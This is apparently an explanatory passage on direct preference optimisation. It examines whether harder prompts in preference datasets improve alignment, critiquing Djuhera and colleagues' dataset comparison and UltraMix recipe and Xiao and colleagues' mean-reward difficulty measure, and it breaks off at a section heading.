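# Do harder prompts in preference data give stronger alignment after direct preference optimisation?

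## Preference data, direct preference optimisation and the question about hard prompts

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for the last stage of training a language model. By then the model already writes fluent text and follows instructions, and DPO trains it to give answers that people prefer. Each training example contains a prompt and two answers, one marked as better, and training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a separate model to score answers and then trains the language model to earn high scores. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a scoring model or reinforcement learning.

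DPO learns from a fixed collection of comparisons, so its results depend heavily on which prompts are chosen. Hard prompts may be worth more than easy ones, because a model that already answers a question well has little left to learn from it. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five public datasets in *When Data Is the Algorithm* and drew a similar conclusion. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models separately on hard and easier prompts and reached the opposite conclusion. The two studies differ in how they score difficulty, where their answers come from and what they count as success, so comparing their results requires accounting for these differences first.

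### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response (the answer marked better) and a rejected response (the answer marked worse). The prompts can come from almost any source. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), one of the most widely used public datasets, takes 63,967 prompts from six existing collections. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT, where users post their conversations with ChatGPT. Others came from FLAN, a large set of academic language tasks phrased as instructions, and from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. A prompt in such a dataset may be a trivia question or a request for working software.

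The answers can come from the model in training or from other models. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, the developer samples both answers from the model as it stands before DPO begins. Researchers call such answers on-policy, because "policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model in training. The label is only approximate here, since the model drifts away from its earlier answers as training goes on. Off-policy answers come from elsewhere. Cui and colleagues had four models answer each prompt, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models, pairs one answer from the model in training with one from an outside model for some of its prompts. In Code-Preference-Pairs, one of the five datasets that Djuhera and colleagues compared, the rejected answers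 are working code with bugs inserted.

The source of the responses matters a good deal for hard prompts. An outside model may supply a good answer to a question the trained model cannot handle, but if the responses are on-policy, the chosen one can be no better than the trained model's best attempt.

The next step is to rank the answers. For HelpSteer2, more than 1,000 human annotators scored responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and Djuhera and colleagues turned those scores into pairs by comparing the means. Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to score all four answers to a prompt together, rating each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The cheapest option is a reward model, which is trained on earlier comparisons to give any answer a single score that predicts human preference, so no person needs to read the new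 answers. Xiao and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the model in training, scored them with a public reward model, and kept the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest as rejected.

These rankings are not fully reliable. When Djuhera and colleagues ran an independent reward model over their five datasets, its ranking matched the recorded order in only 70–80% of pairs in four of them. Some of the mismatches are surely the reward model's own errors, so they can't all be counted as wrong labels. But some rankings are arbitrary, because GPT-4 sometimes gave the chosen and the rejected response in UltraFeedback the same score. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained one model with DPO on 14 preference datasets and concluded that the quality of the preferences mattered more than the quality of the responses.

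### The DPO loss

DPO starts from the same goal as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Suppose a function $r(x, y)$ gives the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The developer wants a model whose answers earn high reward on average, with a penalty for straying far from the model's starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

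Here $\pi$ is the policy, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the model at the start of DPO. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on that difference.

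This problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, then divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the results sum to one. Turned around, the same equation expresses the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it far too expensive to compute. The way round it is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, in which the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. What remains is the DPO loss:

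$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The subscripts $c$ and $r$ mark the chosen and rejected responses, $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs in the dataset. The sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference model's. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the penalty for straying from the reference model no longer has its own term, but enters through the reference model's place in these rewards.

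At the first training step, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is one half and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and, after some training, the policy gives the chosen response about 7.4 times the reference model's probability (a log ratio of 2) and the rejected response about a twentieth of it (a log ratio of −3). The difference between the log ratios is 5, and multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 0.5. The sigmoid of 0.5 is about 0.62, so the loss on this pair has fallen to about 0.47.

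Each update takes a batch of preference pairs, compares the policy's probability for each response with the reference model's, and adjusts the policy's weights to make the chosen responses more probable relative to the rejected ones. The reference model does not change.

The direct preference optimisation loss has no term that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same best policy. If every answer to a hard question earned three points less than a comparable answer to an easy one, the three points would cancel just as $Z(x)$ does. Difficulty can therefore affect training only through the two responses and which of them is preferred.

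The policy also generates no answers while DPO trains it. Ivison and colleagues contrast this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning method, in which the model generates new answers throughout training and a reward model scores them. With PPO, the model can attempt a hard prompt repeatedly as it improves, whereas in DPO the prompt comes with two finished answers. The intuition that people learn by struggling with hard problems therefore applies poorly to DPO.

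### What counts as alignment

In AI safety, "alignment" usually refers to whether a system pursues the aims its developers intend, including when it could do harm. In the literature on preference data, it has a narrower meaning of higher scores after preference training on a handful of public benchmarks, which seldom measure safety.

Djuhera and colleagues average 14 benchmarks. A program can mark the answers to most of them, including exam questions across many subjects (MMLU), graduate-level science (GPQA), school and competition mathematics (GSM8K and MATH) and short programming tasks (HumanEval). TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, comes closest to alignment in the wider sense. One of the 14, IFEval, tests whether a model follows instructions. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built it from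 541 prompts containing 25 types of instruction that a program can verify, such as a minimum word count, a ban on commas or an answer entirely in capital letters. The score measures only whether the response met the instructions, so a dull or wrong response can pass.

Xiao and colleagues instead rely on benchmarks in which one language model judges another's answers. Their main benchmark is AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 instructions. The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, then estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

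The judge favours long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. To correct for this, they fit a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction, then recompute the win rate with the length difference set to zero. With this length-controlled win rate, the same two prompts gave 41.9% and 51.6%. The corrected score can still be manipulated to some extent. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% as its target length changed. A gap of two or three points between two training sets is therefore weak evidence that one set is better when their models also write answers of different lengths.

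Arena-Hard works in a similar way on prompts chosen to be demanding. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, began with 200,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. GPT-4 Turbo counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had, and the researchers discarded those with fewer than six before sampling 500 from a range of topics. The seven include complexity, problem-solving and domain knowledge, which sound like difficulty, but also specificity, which means asking for a well-defined output without ambiguity and is closer to good drafting. A "hard" prompt in this benchmark is therefore nearly always a clear one as well, and difficulty and clarity overlap in the same way in training data.

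These scores can rise while safety falls. Ivison and colleagues, who included safety as one of six categories, found that DPO on comparisons made by Chatbot Arena users in 2024 raised their model's instruction-following average from 44.2 to 50.7 but cut its safety average from 91.8 to 58.1. On AlpacaEval alone, that dataset would have looked like a success. Studies that report "stronger alignment" from hard prompts are reporting better test scores, and they usually do not measure whether the model has become safer.

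### Three claims about difficulty

People who say that difficulty helps preference training may mean any of the following.

- **Good datasets contain hard prompts.** This is an observation about collections that already exist. Djuhera and colleagues found mostly medium and hard prompts in theirs and suggested that such prompts bring stronger alignment.
- **Replacing easy prompts with equally many hard ones improves the model.** This is a claim about an intervention, and a test of it has to build two training sets of the same size and train the same model on each.
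- **Pairs that are hard to tell apart teach more.** This concerns the two responses, and it could be true or false at any level of prompt difficulty.

A developer with the money for 10,000 pairs needs to know whether replacing easier prompts with harder ones would improve alignment. Comparing existing datasets cannot answer this, because a dataset with many hard prompts may also have clearer wording, better answers, more mathematics or more pairs, any of which could explain a good score. Xiao and colleagues came much closer to testing it by comparing the hardest quarter of the UltraFeedback prompts with equally large random samples from the other three quarters. Their comparison still changes the answers along with the prompts, but it keeps the number of prompts and the recipe the same.

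Researchers use "difficulty" for both prompts and pairs of answers, but claims about the two need to be kept separate because one can be high when the other is low. Prompt difficulty is how hard an instruction is to answer well. Some researchers have a language model label it from the prompt alone, and others compute it from the scores of sampled answers. Pair difficulty is how hard it is to tell, or to learn, which of two answers is better. A common sign is a small reward gap, which is the chosen answer's reward score minus the rejected answer's.

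A hard prompt can have a preference pair that is easy to judge. For example, most people and many small models would fail to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers of the form 4k + 3. But if the chosen response is a complete proof and the rejected response only says that the statement is obvious, a judge who could not have written the proof can still see which response attempts one.

A very easy prompt, such as "What is the capital of France?", might be paired with the chosen response "Paris." and the rejected response "The capital of France is Paris." Both answers are correct, reasonable judges would disagree about which is better, and a model trained on the pair would learn at most to prefer shorter answers. Public datasets contain many near-ties like this one. In HelpSteer2, Djuhera and colleagues found reward gaps clustered around zero, and in Code-Preference-Pairs some of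 the paired programs do exactly the same thing, with the chosen one only adding comments. A developer could discard every such pair, or train only on them, without making the average prompt harder.

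## The original claim: five open preference datasets compared

Djuhera and colleagues posted *When Data Is the Algorithm* in November 2025, and a revised version appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They mainly wanted to know which public preference datasets work best and why, rather than how prompt difficulty affects results. Earlier studies had trained different models with different settings, so nobody could tell whether a better score came from the data or the training.

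### The benchmark

The largest of the five datasets is about 25 times the size of the smallest. TuluDPO, the preference data from the Tulu 3 recipe, has 272,898 pairs and merges more than seven earlier collections. UltraFeedback covers just over 60,000 prompts. Code-Preference-Pairs has more than 55,000 pairs, all programming tasks. ORPO, which shares its name with a training method, is a mixture of 44,218 pairs and includes only chosen responses above a minimum reward score. HelpSteer (in its second version, HelpSteer2) has 10,681 prompts.

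Every run started from a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. For the two main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, Djuhera and colleagues did this fine-tuning themselves, using the same examples for both. They then trained each model with DPO on each dataset separately, with one pass through the data, batches of 128 pairs, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a β of 5. This β is much larger than the 0.1 in the worked example above because they used a version of the loss that divides each response's log-probability by its length in tokens, which makes the numbers that β multiplies much smaller.

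They repeated the comparison on six more open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, starting from the developers' published fine-tuned versions. The settings differ somewhat between these models but are the same across datasets for each model. The table gives the averages over the 14 benchmarks for the two main models.

| Training data | Size | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
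| SFT only, no DPO | – | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| ORPO | 44,218 pairs | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| UltraFeedback | over 60,000 prompts | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| HelpSteer | 10,681 prompts | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | over 55,000 pairs | 50.16 | 58.11 |

TuluDPO ranks first for both models and for the other six. Second place for those six is uncertain because the ORPO and UltraFeedback averages are swapped between the paper's summary table and its model-by-model tables.

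The average gains combine very different results on individual benchmarks. On Llama, four of the 14 benchmarks account for about 70% of TuluDPO's gain. TruthfulQA, IFEval, MATH and HumanEval each rose by roughly 8 to 11 points, while two other scores fell slightly. Code-Preference-Pairs raised Llama's average by only 0.07 because its gains and losses nearly cancelled out. It raised the HumanEval programming score from 57.93 to 70.68 but lowered others, including ARC-C, a set of school science questions, which fell from 54.95 to 45.05.

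The fixed settings also mean that models trained on larger datasets get more training. With one pass through the data and 128 pairs to a batch, a model trained on TuluDPO receives about 2,130 updates, while one trained on HelpSteer receives about 83 if each prompt supplies one pair. This is a fair way to compare the datasets as released, which is what Djuhera and colleagues set out to do, but a poor way to find out which property of a dataset matters, because the amount of training differs too.

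### The wording of the claim

Djuhera and colleagues had a language model label the difficulty of each prompt in the datasets on a five-step scale from "very easy" to "very hard". The model labelled most prompts medium or hard, and a smaller share easy. They took this as a sign that preference datasets favour challenging material, which "may help induce stronger alignment and improved downstream performance".

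A few lines later, a firmer version of the claim appears in a list of patterns in the data: "stronger alignment is elicited by more challenging instructions". This version drops the "may" and is about what hard prompts do rather than what the datasets contain. In a chart caption, datasets include challenging prompts "to encourage stronger alignment", which suggests that the builders picked the prompts for that purpose.

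There is a smaller slip in the cautious version. It refers to challenging "instruction-response pairs", although the label describes the prompt alone.

The claim is a minor part of the paper. The abstract does not mention difficulty. The three findings in the introduction concern pairs in the wrong order, the link between prompt quality and reward scores, and the need to combine several filters. In the conclusion, difficulty is one of four things a good recipe should take into account. Still, the sentence in the list is a causal claim, and a developer who believed it would look for harder prompts.

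### From a description to a cause

The reasoning behind the claim seems to be that these datasets improve models, that their prompts are mostly medium or hard, and that medium and hard prompts therefore improve models. The same reasoning would work for English. In four of the five datasets 96–99% of the samples are in English, so English prompts must give stronger alignment too. Djuhera and colleagues draw no such conclusion. They leave language out of their recipe because, in their earlier work on supervised fine-tuning, it had no significant correlation with performance. (TuluDPO, the best of the five, has the largest share of other languages, at about 12%.)

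A feature that all the datasets share cannot explain why some work better than others. Testing the effect of difficulty would require at least one dataset of mostly easy prompts, and the comparison has none. The five may well differ somewhat in their mix of medium and hard prompts, but Djuhera and colleagues do not rank them by difficulty or compare such a ranking with the scores. Even if they had, the comparison would have only five data points.

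Having mostly medium and hard prompts also doesn't guarantee a good result. SmolLM-3-3B, one of the six additional models, averaged 46.61 before DPO. Training on HelpSteer lowered that to 46.51, and Code-Preference-Pairs lowered it to 45.92. A third dataset, either ORPO or UltraFeedback depending on which table is right, lowered it to 45.69.

The datasets differ in many other ways, most obviously in size. ORPO has a larger share of mathematics than TuluDPO (29% against 17%), yet both main models scored higher on the MATH benchmark after training on TuluDPO. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that the number of examples, and perhaps their quality, may matter more than their share. Based on their percentages, TuluDPO has about 45,600 mathematics pairs, which is more than the total number of pairs in ORPO. Size cannot be the whole explanation either, since both main models performed better after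 training on ORPO than on the larger UltraFeedback. The datasets also differ in who or what wrote the answers, how the builders ranked them, and what the prompts are about.

Three of the five datasets draw on the same pool of prompts. TuluDPO contains a substantial part of UltraFeedback, and the documentation of Oumi, an open-source toolkit for training models, lists a cleaned version of UltraFeedback among the seven parts of the ORPO mixture. A prompt that appears in two datasets is equally difficult in both, so any advantage of one over the other must come from the responses, the rankings or the rest of the data.

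A weaker version of the claim is that several teams may have independently ended up with hard prompts because they had learned from experience that such prompts work. This has some support, since UltraFeedback and Code-Preference-Pairs both draw partly on Evol-Instruct, a method in which a language model rewrites instructions to make them more complex. But HelpSteer's prompts come mainly from ShareGPT, so they are largely whatever people happened to ask ChatGPT, and most of them are also medium or hard. Without labels for a sample of ordinary user requests, it is hard to know whether the builders favoured difficult prompts or whether the labelling model labels most requests medium or hard.

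### UltraMix

Djuhera and colleagues then did something closer to an experiment. They used their labels to build a new dataset, UltraMix, out of the other five, and it beat all of them. Because difficulty is one of the labels in the recipe, the result might look like support for the claim. The recipe has five steps:

1. Keep a pair only if the prompt's quality label is "good" or "excellent", its difficulty label is above "very easy", and a reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one.
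2. Drop the pairs whose chosen responses fall in the lowest quarter of reward scores for their dataset. For Code-Preference-Pairs, keep only the top fifth, so that programming does not crowd out everything else.
3. Remove duplicate prompts, which leaves about 170,000 pairs.
4. Add 17,000 pairs, mainly mathematics and programming, in which the reward model agrees with the recorded order.
5. Add 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with high reward scores, accepting prompts of only "average" quality.

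The last two steps are meant to correct weaknesses that appeared after step 3, when both models did worse than with TuluDPO on IFEval and the programming benchmarks. Djuhera and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of information-seeking and reasoning prompts and of mathematics and code examples. Their tables give different figures for the size of the shortage, though both show a drop. For example, information-seeking prompts make up 48.6% of TuluDPO in one table and 38.3% in another.

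The finished dataset, UltraMix, has about 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO. It raised the average score from 53.96 to 56.04 on Llama and from 59.56 to 62.05 on Qwen, and it beat TuluDPO by 1.1 to 1.9 points on each of the other six models. Djuhera and colleagues report a single score for each combination of model and dataset, without error bars, but a gain on all eight models is unlikely to be luck.

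The recipe uses difficulty only in step 1, where the rule removes prompts at the lowest of the five levels. Easy and very hard prompts both pass, so we cannot tell from this rule whether hard prompts are better than medium ones, or medium better than easy. The rule probably removed few pairs, given how the labels are distributed. Djuhera and colleagues justify it by a "low correlation with downstream performance", but they don't report the value of that correlation.

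The order of the steps is another reason to doubt that difficulty explains most of the gain. After step 3, when the difficulty rule already applied, the mixture was ahead of TuluDPO by 0.20 points on Llama and 0.92 on Qwen, and slightly behind on the two SmolLM models. Most of the final gain came with steps 4 and 5, which target subjects and the number of examples.

Reward scores in these datasets tend to rise with the difficulty label, so the cut-off in step 2 may have removed easier prompts more often than harder ones. UltraMix could then be harder on average than TuluDPO, although Djuhera and colleagues do not report whether it is. Even if it is harder, its chosen responses also have higher reward scores, its prompts are clearer and its pairs are more often in the right order, and any of these differences could have produced the two-point difference in results.

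About 81% of UltraMix comes from TuluDPO, and Djuhera and colleagues describe the recipe as a filtering of that dataset. Judging by their source figures, step 5 also seems to have done more than add 3,000 pairs. UltraFeedback's share fell from 9.2% to 4.4% in that step, or from about 17,000 pairs to about 8,000. Pairs from TuluDPO must have replaced many of them, perhaps because the second removal of duplicates tended to keep TuluDPO's version of a shared prompt. So even the last small gain, 0.68 points on Llama, cannot be attributed to the 3,000 added pairs alone.

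### The ablations

Djuhera and colleagues ran several ablations on UltraMix, each removing one part of the method to see how much the result depended on it. In a separate experiment, they removed only the misordered pairs, those in which the reward model prefers the rejected response, from the original datasets.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
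| TuluDPO without misordered pairs | 54.94 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix after step 3 | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix after step 4 | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| UltraMix, complete | 56.04 | 62.05 |
| Recipe without the reward filter | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| Prompt-quality filter only | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| Reward filter only | 51.74 | 57.77 |

None of these runs isolates difficulty. No run drops only the "very easy" rule, and none filters on difficulty alone. Djuhera and colleagues also don't test a stricter cut-off, such as keeping only prompts labelled hard or very hard. Their ablations cover reward, prompt quality and subject, and they conclude that the combination of filters works where the single filters fail.

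The experiment on misordered pairs is the most informative because it applies one simple rule to an existing dataset. Removing those pairs from TuluDPO gained 0.98 points on Llama and 0.92 on Qwen. That is nearly half of UltraMix's advantage on Llama and more than a third of it on Qwen, without any rule about difficulty. The same filter improved the average for all five datasets on both models, by between 0.46 and 1.54 points. It also changes which prompts remain and how many, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of response order. Nor is the reward model fully independent of the datasets, since its training data included UltraFeedback. But the gains came with fewer pairs and less training, which makes response order a much better-supported explanation than prompt difficulty.

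Some of the other ablations are harder to interpret. The reward filter alone gave Llama 51.74, about three points below TuluDPO without its misordered pairs, although both runs rest on the same idea. The difference may arise because the first run draws on all five datasets and the second on one, but Djuhera and colleagues do not discuss it. They also compare UltraMix with a filter that keeps only pairs with large reward gaps. When they combine this filter with their quality filter, the scores are identical to those of UltraMix after step 3 on all 14 benchmarks, for both models. Two different training sets are very unlikely to produce identical scores, so one set of numbers is probably a copy of the other, and the comparison is best left aside until someone repeats it.

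Djuhera and colleagues also leave difficulty out of their theoretical explanation for their results. They argue that clearer prompts make preferences less ambiguous, that removing misordered pairs prevents updates in the wrong direction, and that rebalancing subjects shifts training towards areas with many good pairs. All of this could hold for a dataset of easy prompts.

They acknowledge several limits. A language model assigned the labels for difficulty, quality and subject, and they accept that its subjectivity and the reward model's biases may have made some labels wrong. A better judge might change the results. They studied only DPO, and other training methods may need different data. They tried only a few cut-offs and ways of balancing subjects, because testing more would have taken too much computing. UltraMix also inherits any gaps and biases in its sources. They do not mention that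 they didn't test the claim about challenging prompts.

It would not be difficult to test this with their data. They have published the labels for every pair, so anyone could run the equal-size comparison on easy and hard prompts from TuluDPO, matched on prompt quality and subject. They report that training Llama-3.1-8B on all of TuluDPO took about 11 GPU hours.

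## How prompt difficulty is labelled

To label prompts as easy or hard, Djuhera and colleagues used judged difficulty, the grade a language model gives after reading the prompt. Xiao and colleagues used measured difficulty, which they computed from the scores of sampled answers. The two methods can give the same prompt opposite labels.

### Judged difficulty and the Magpie procedure

Djuhera and colleagues took their labelling procedure from *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). Xu and colleagues had noticed that a chat model will write a plausible user request when given only the marker that opens a user's turn. They generated 4 million requests this way, too many to read, so they had a language model label each one for subject, quality and difficulty.

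The labelling model, or judge, receives the request inside a fixed template and fills in three fields in order. It describes what the user wants, then what a model would need to know to solve the task, and finally picks one of the five grades from very easy to very hard. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so what the judge writes in the first two fields can influence the grade.

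The template does not define the five difficulty grades, although the matching template for prompt quality describes each grade in a sentence or two. It also does not specify who should find the request hard, so the judge has to choose. A question about contract law might be hard for a schoolchild, easy for a solicitor and somewhere in between for a language model with 8 billion parameters.

Researchers also describe the label slightly differently. Xu and colleagues define it as the level of knowledge a task requires. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of data for supervised fine-tuning, describes it as covering complex reasoning as well as specialised knowledge. Some tasks require more of one than the other. For example, one of the requests that Magpie produced is a riddle about three switches and three light bulbs, in which you may enter the room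 with the bulbs only once. Solving it from scratch takes some thought but almost no specialised knowledge. The riddle is also very well known, so a model may remember the answer. The judge sees no attempted answers, so it can only guess whether the riddle would be hard for a model.

Xu and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the judge. Djuhera and colleagues used the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in both of their studies. For the June 2025 study, they also added an example to each template and wrote software that could read badly formatted output, after which labelling failed for fewer than 3% of samples. They also gave the judge the whole history of conversations with several turns. That history includes some of the assistant's answers, so those labels don't describe the prompt alone.

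The procedure takes little compute, since the judge writes only a few lines per prompt and no answers have to be generated or scored. The labels also stay the same whichever model the developer trains, so they are convenient for comparing datasets but do not reflect when a prompt has become easy for a better model.

### How far to trust the judged labels

In their November study, Djuhera and colleagues said they chose their judge for its reliability in labelling difficulty and quality, and cited their June paper as evidence. But that paper compared judges on quality, not difficulty. They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2-72B-Instruct label the quality of prompts in subsets of 30,000 samples from two fine-tuning datasets, Tulu and SmolTalk. Qwen gave the top grade, "excellent", far more often. They treated this as a bias and chose Llama, which spread its labels more evenly.

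An even spread of labels is useful for sorting prompts, but it is not evidence that the labels are right. If most of the prompts really were excellent, Qwen's labels would be the more accurate ones. Someone would have to check a sample by hand to find out.

Xu and colleagues worried that a Llama judge might favour requests written by a Llama model, so they had Qwen-2-7B-Instruct relabel one of their datasets. Qwen gave higher grades for both quality and difficulty, and they concluded that the dataset's quality was robust to the choice of judge. But some prompts must have moved up a difficulty grade when only the judge changed, so a rule such as "keep everything above medium" would select different prompts depending on the judge. They compared only the overall distributions of grades, which cannot show whether the two judges ranked the prompts similarly.

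The grades are also coarse. In the June study, the judge labelled about 50% of the Tulu fine-tuning data as hard, 21% as easy, 18% as medium and 8% as very hard. A developer could not select the hardest quarter of this dataset from the labels alone, because the top grade is too small and the top two together contain 58% of the samples. The developer would have to choose among the hard prompts at random or by some other property. The top grade may also reflect a different kind of difficulty from the one a developer expects. Djuhera and colleagues found that very hard prompts typically called for intricate judgements, for example about current politics. Such questions are hard because people disagree about the answers, which is different from the difficulty of a long proof.

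Another finding from Xu and colleagues suggests that the difficulty label may reflect how odd a request is as well as how hard it is. When they made the model choose its words more randomly, the requests it wrote became more diverse and, on average, harder and slightly lower in quality. The model may have reached rarer and more demanding topics, but it may also have written stranger requests that the judge found hard to interpret. The averages are consistent with both explanations. Lower quality didn't always come with greater difficulty, though. When Xu and colleagues placed a general instruction about being a helpful assistant before the user's turn, the requests became both easier and worse.

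None of these comparisons uses human ratings of difficulty or counts how often models fail on the prompts. The labels can probably separate a request for a proof from a greeting, but there is little evidence that they separate medium prompts from hard ones.

### Counting what a prompt asks for

Some measures replace the judge's overall impression with a count. One counts the separate intents in a prompt, so "translate this letter, shorten it and suggest a subject line" has three. Another counts constraints, meaning conditions the answer must meet, such as the word limits and format rules in IFEval. The score behind Arena-Hard is also a count, although it mixes difficulty with clarity.

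Counts are easier to explain and reproduce than grades, but they mainly measure how much a prompt asks for, and a short request can be very hard. "Prove Goldbach's conjecture" has one intent and no constraints, but the conjecture remains unproven. A request for a birthday message with six formatting rules would score much higher despite being far easier.

### Measured difficulty: the mean reward

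Xiao and colleagues avoid asking anyone how hard a prompt looks. They sample $N$ answers to the prompt from the model they plan to train, score each with a reward model, and take the average:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r(x, y_j)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_j$ is the $j$-th sampled answer and $r$ is the reward model's score. $D$ is called a difficulty score, but a high value means that the answers scored well and the prompt counts as easy. The quarter of all prompts with the lowest $D$ are treated as the hardest.

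The prompts were the roughly 61,000 in UltraFeedback, and the main reward model was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. The measure was applied to two models, the fine-tuned starting model from the Tulu 3 recipe and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. With 10 answers per prompt, each model had to generate more than 600,000 answers before training could begin, so the measure takes far more compute than a judge's label.

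A difficulty score based on mean reward is specific to the model in training. It is also continuous, so a developer can select exactly the hardest quarter, or the easiest 30%, of any collection. But the score depends on the reward model as much as on the answers. A prompt can have a low mean reward because the model in training answers it badly, because no good answer is possible, or because the reward model gives low scores to that type of answer.

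### Are ten answers enough?

The score of a single answer is partly luck, so averaging the scores of several answers gives a more reliable result. Suppose the scores of different answers to one prompt vary as much as the true averages of different prompts do. If a researcher scored the prompts twice, each time with one fresh answer per prompt, the two sets of scores would have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging over 10 answers per prompt would raise it to about 0.91, and over 20 to about 0.95. The real figures depend on how much the answers vary, but the example shows why going from one answer to 10 helps far more than going from 10 to 20.

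Xiao and colleagues plotted the distribution of mean rewards for 1, 10 and 20 answers per prompt, and chose 10 because the curves for 10 and 20 were very close. In a footnote, they report that a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing those two distributions gave a p-value below 0.05, which they take as further support for using 10.

Xiao and colleagues wanted to show that the distributions for 10 and 20 answers are nearly the same, but a p-value below 0.05 is evidence that they differ. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative curves of two sets of numbers, which plot the share of values below each point. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets come from the same distribution.

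Ten answers may still be enough, because with a large sample the test can detect differences that have no practical importance. If it covered all 61,000 prompts, a gap of about 0.8 percentage points between the cumulative curves would give a p-value below 0.05. We should also expect a small real difference, because averages of 10 answers are noisier than averages of 20 and so spread out a little more.

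The larger problem is that comparing distributions cannot show whether the ranking is stable. If every easy prompt swapped scores with a hard one, the distribution would stay the same but the ranking would change. A better check would draw two separate sets of 10 answers for each prompt and count how many prompts land in the same quarter both times. Xiao and colleagues do not report this. Ten answers are probably enough for a rough division into quarters, but the arithmetic above is better evidence for this than their test.

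### Does the ranking hold across models?

Xiao and colleagues next checked how much the difficulty ranking depends on the model that writes the answers. They ranked the prompts separately for the Tulu model and a Llama model and found a Spearman correlation of about 0.68 between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. More than 9,000 prompts fell in the hardest quarter for both models. A quarter of UltraFeedback is about 15,000 prompts, so the overlap is roughly 60%, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

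They also kept the answering model fixed and replaced the Skywork reward model with ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, which was trained on different data with a different objective. Prompt difficulty under the two reward models had a correlation of about 0.72, and more than 9,400 prompts were in the hardest quarter under both. Changing the reward model altered the difficulty ranking about as much as changing the answering model did.

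These correlations show that the measure captures more than the peculiarities of one model, but they may overstate how general it is. The Tulu model is a fine-tuned Llama, the same reward model scored both models' answers, and both reward models are built on Llama 3 models. Any tendency these models share would raise the correlations. Even if the correlations are accurate, about 40% of the prompts in one model's hardest quarter are outside the other's, so a list of hard prompts made for one model is only a rough guide for another.

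### The comparison with GPT-4o

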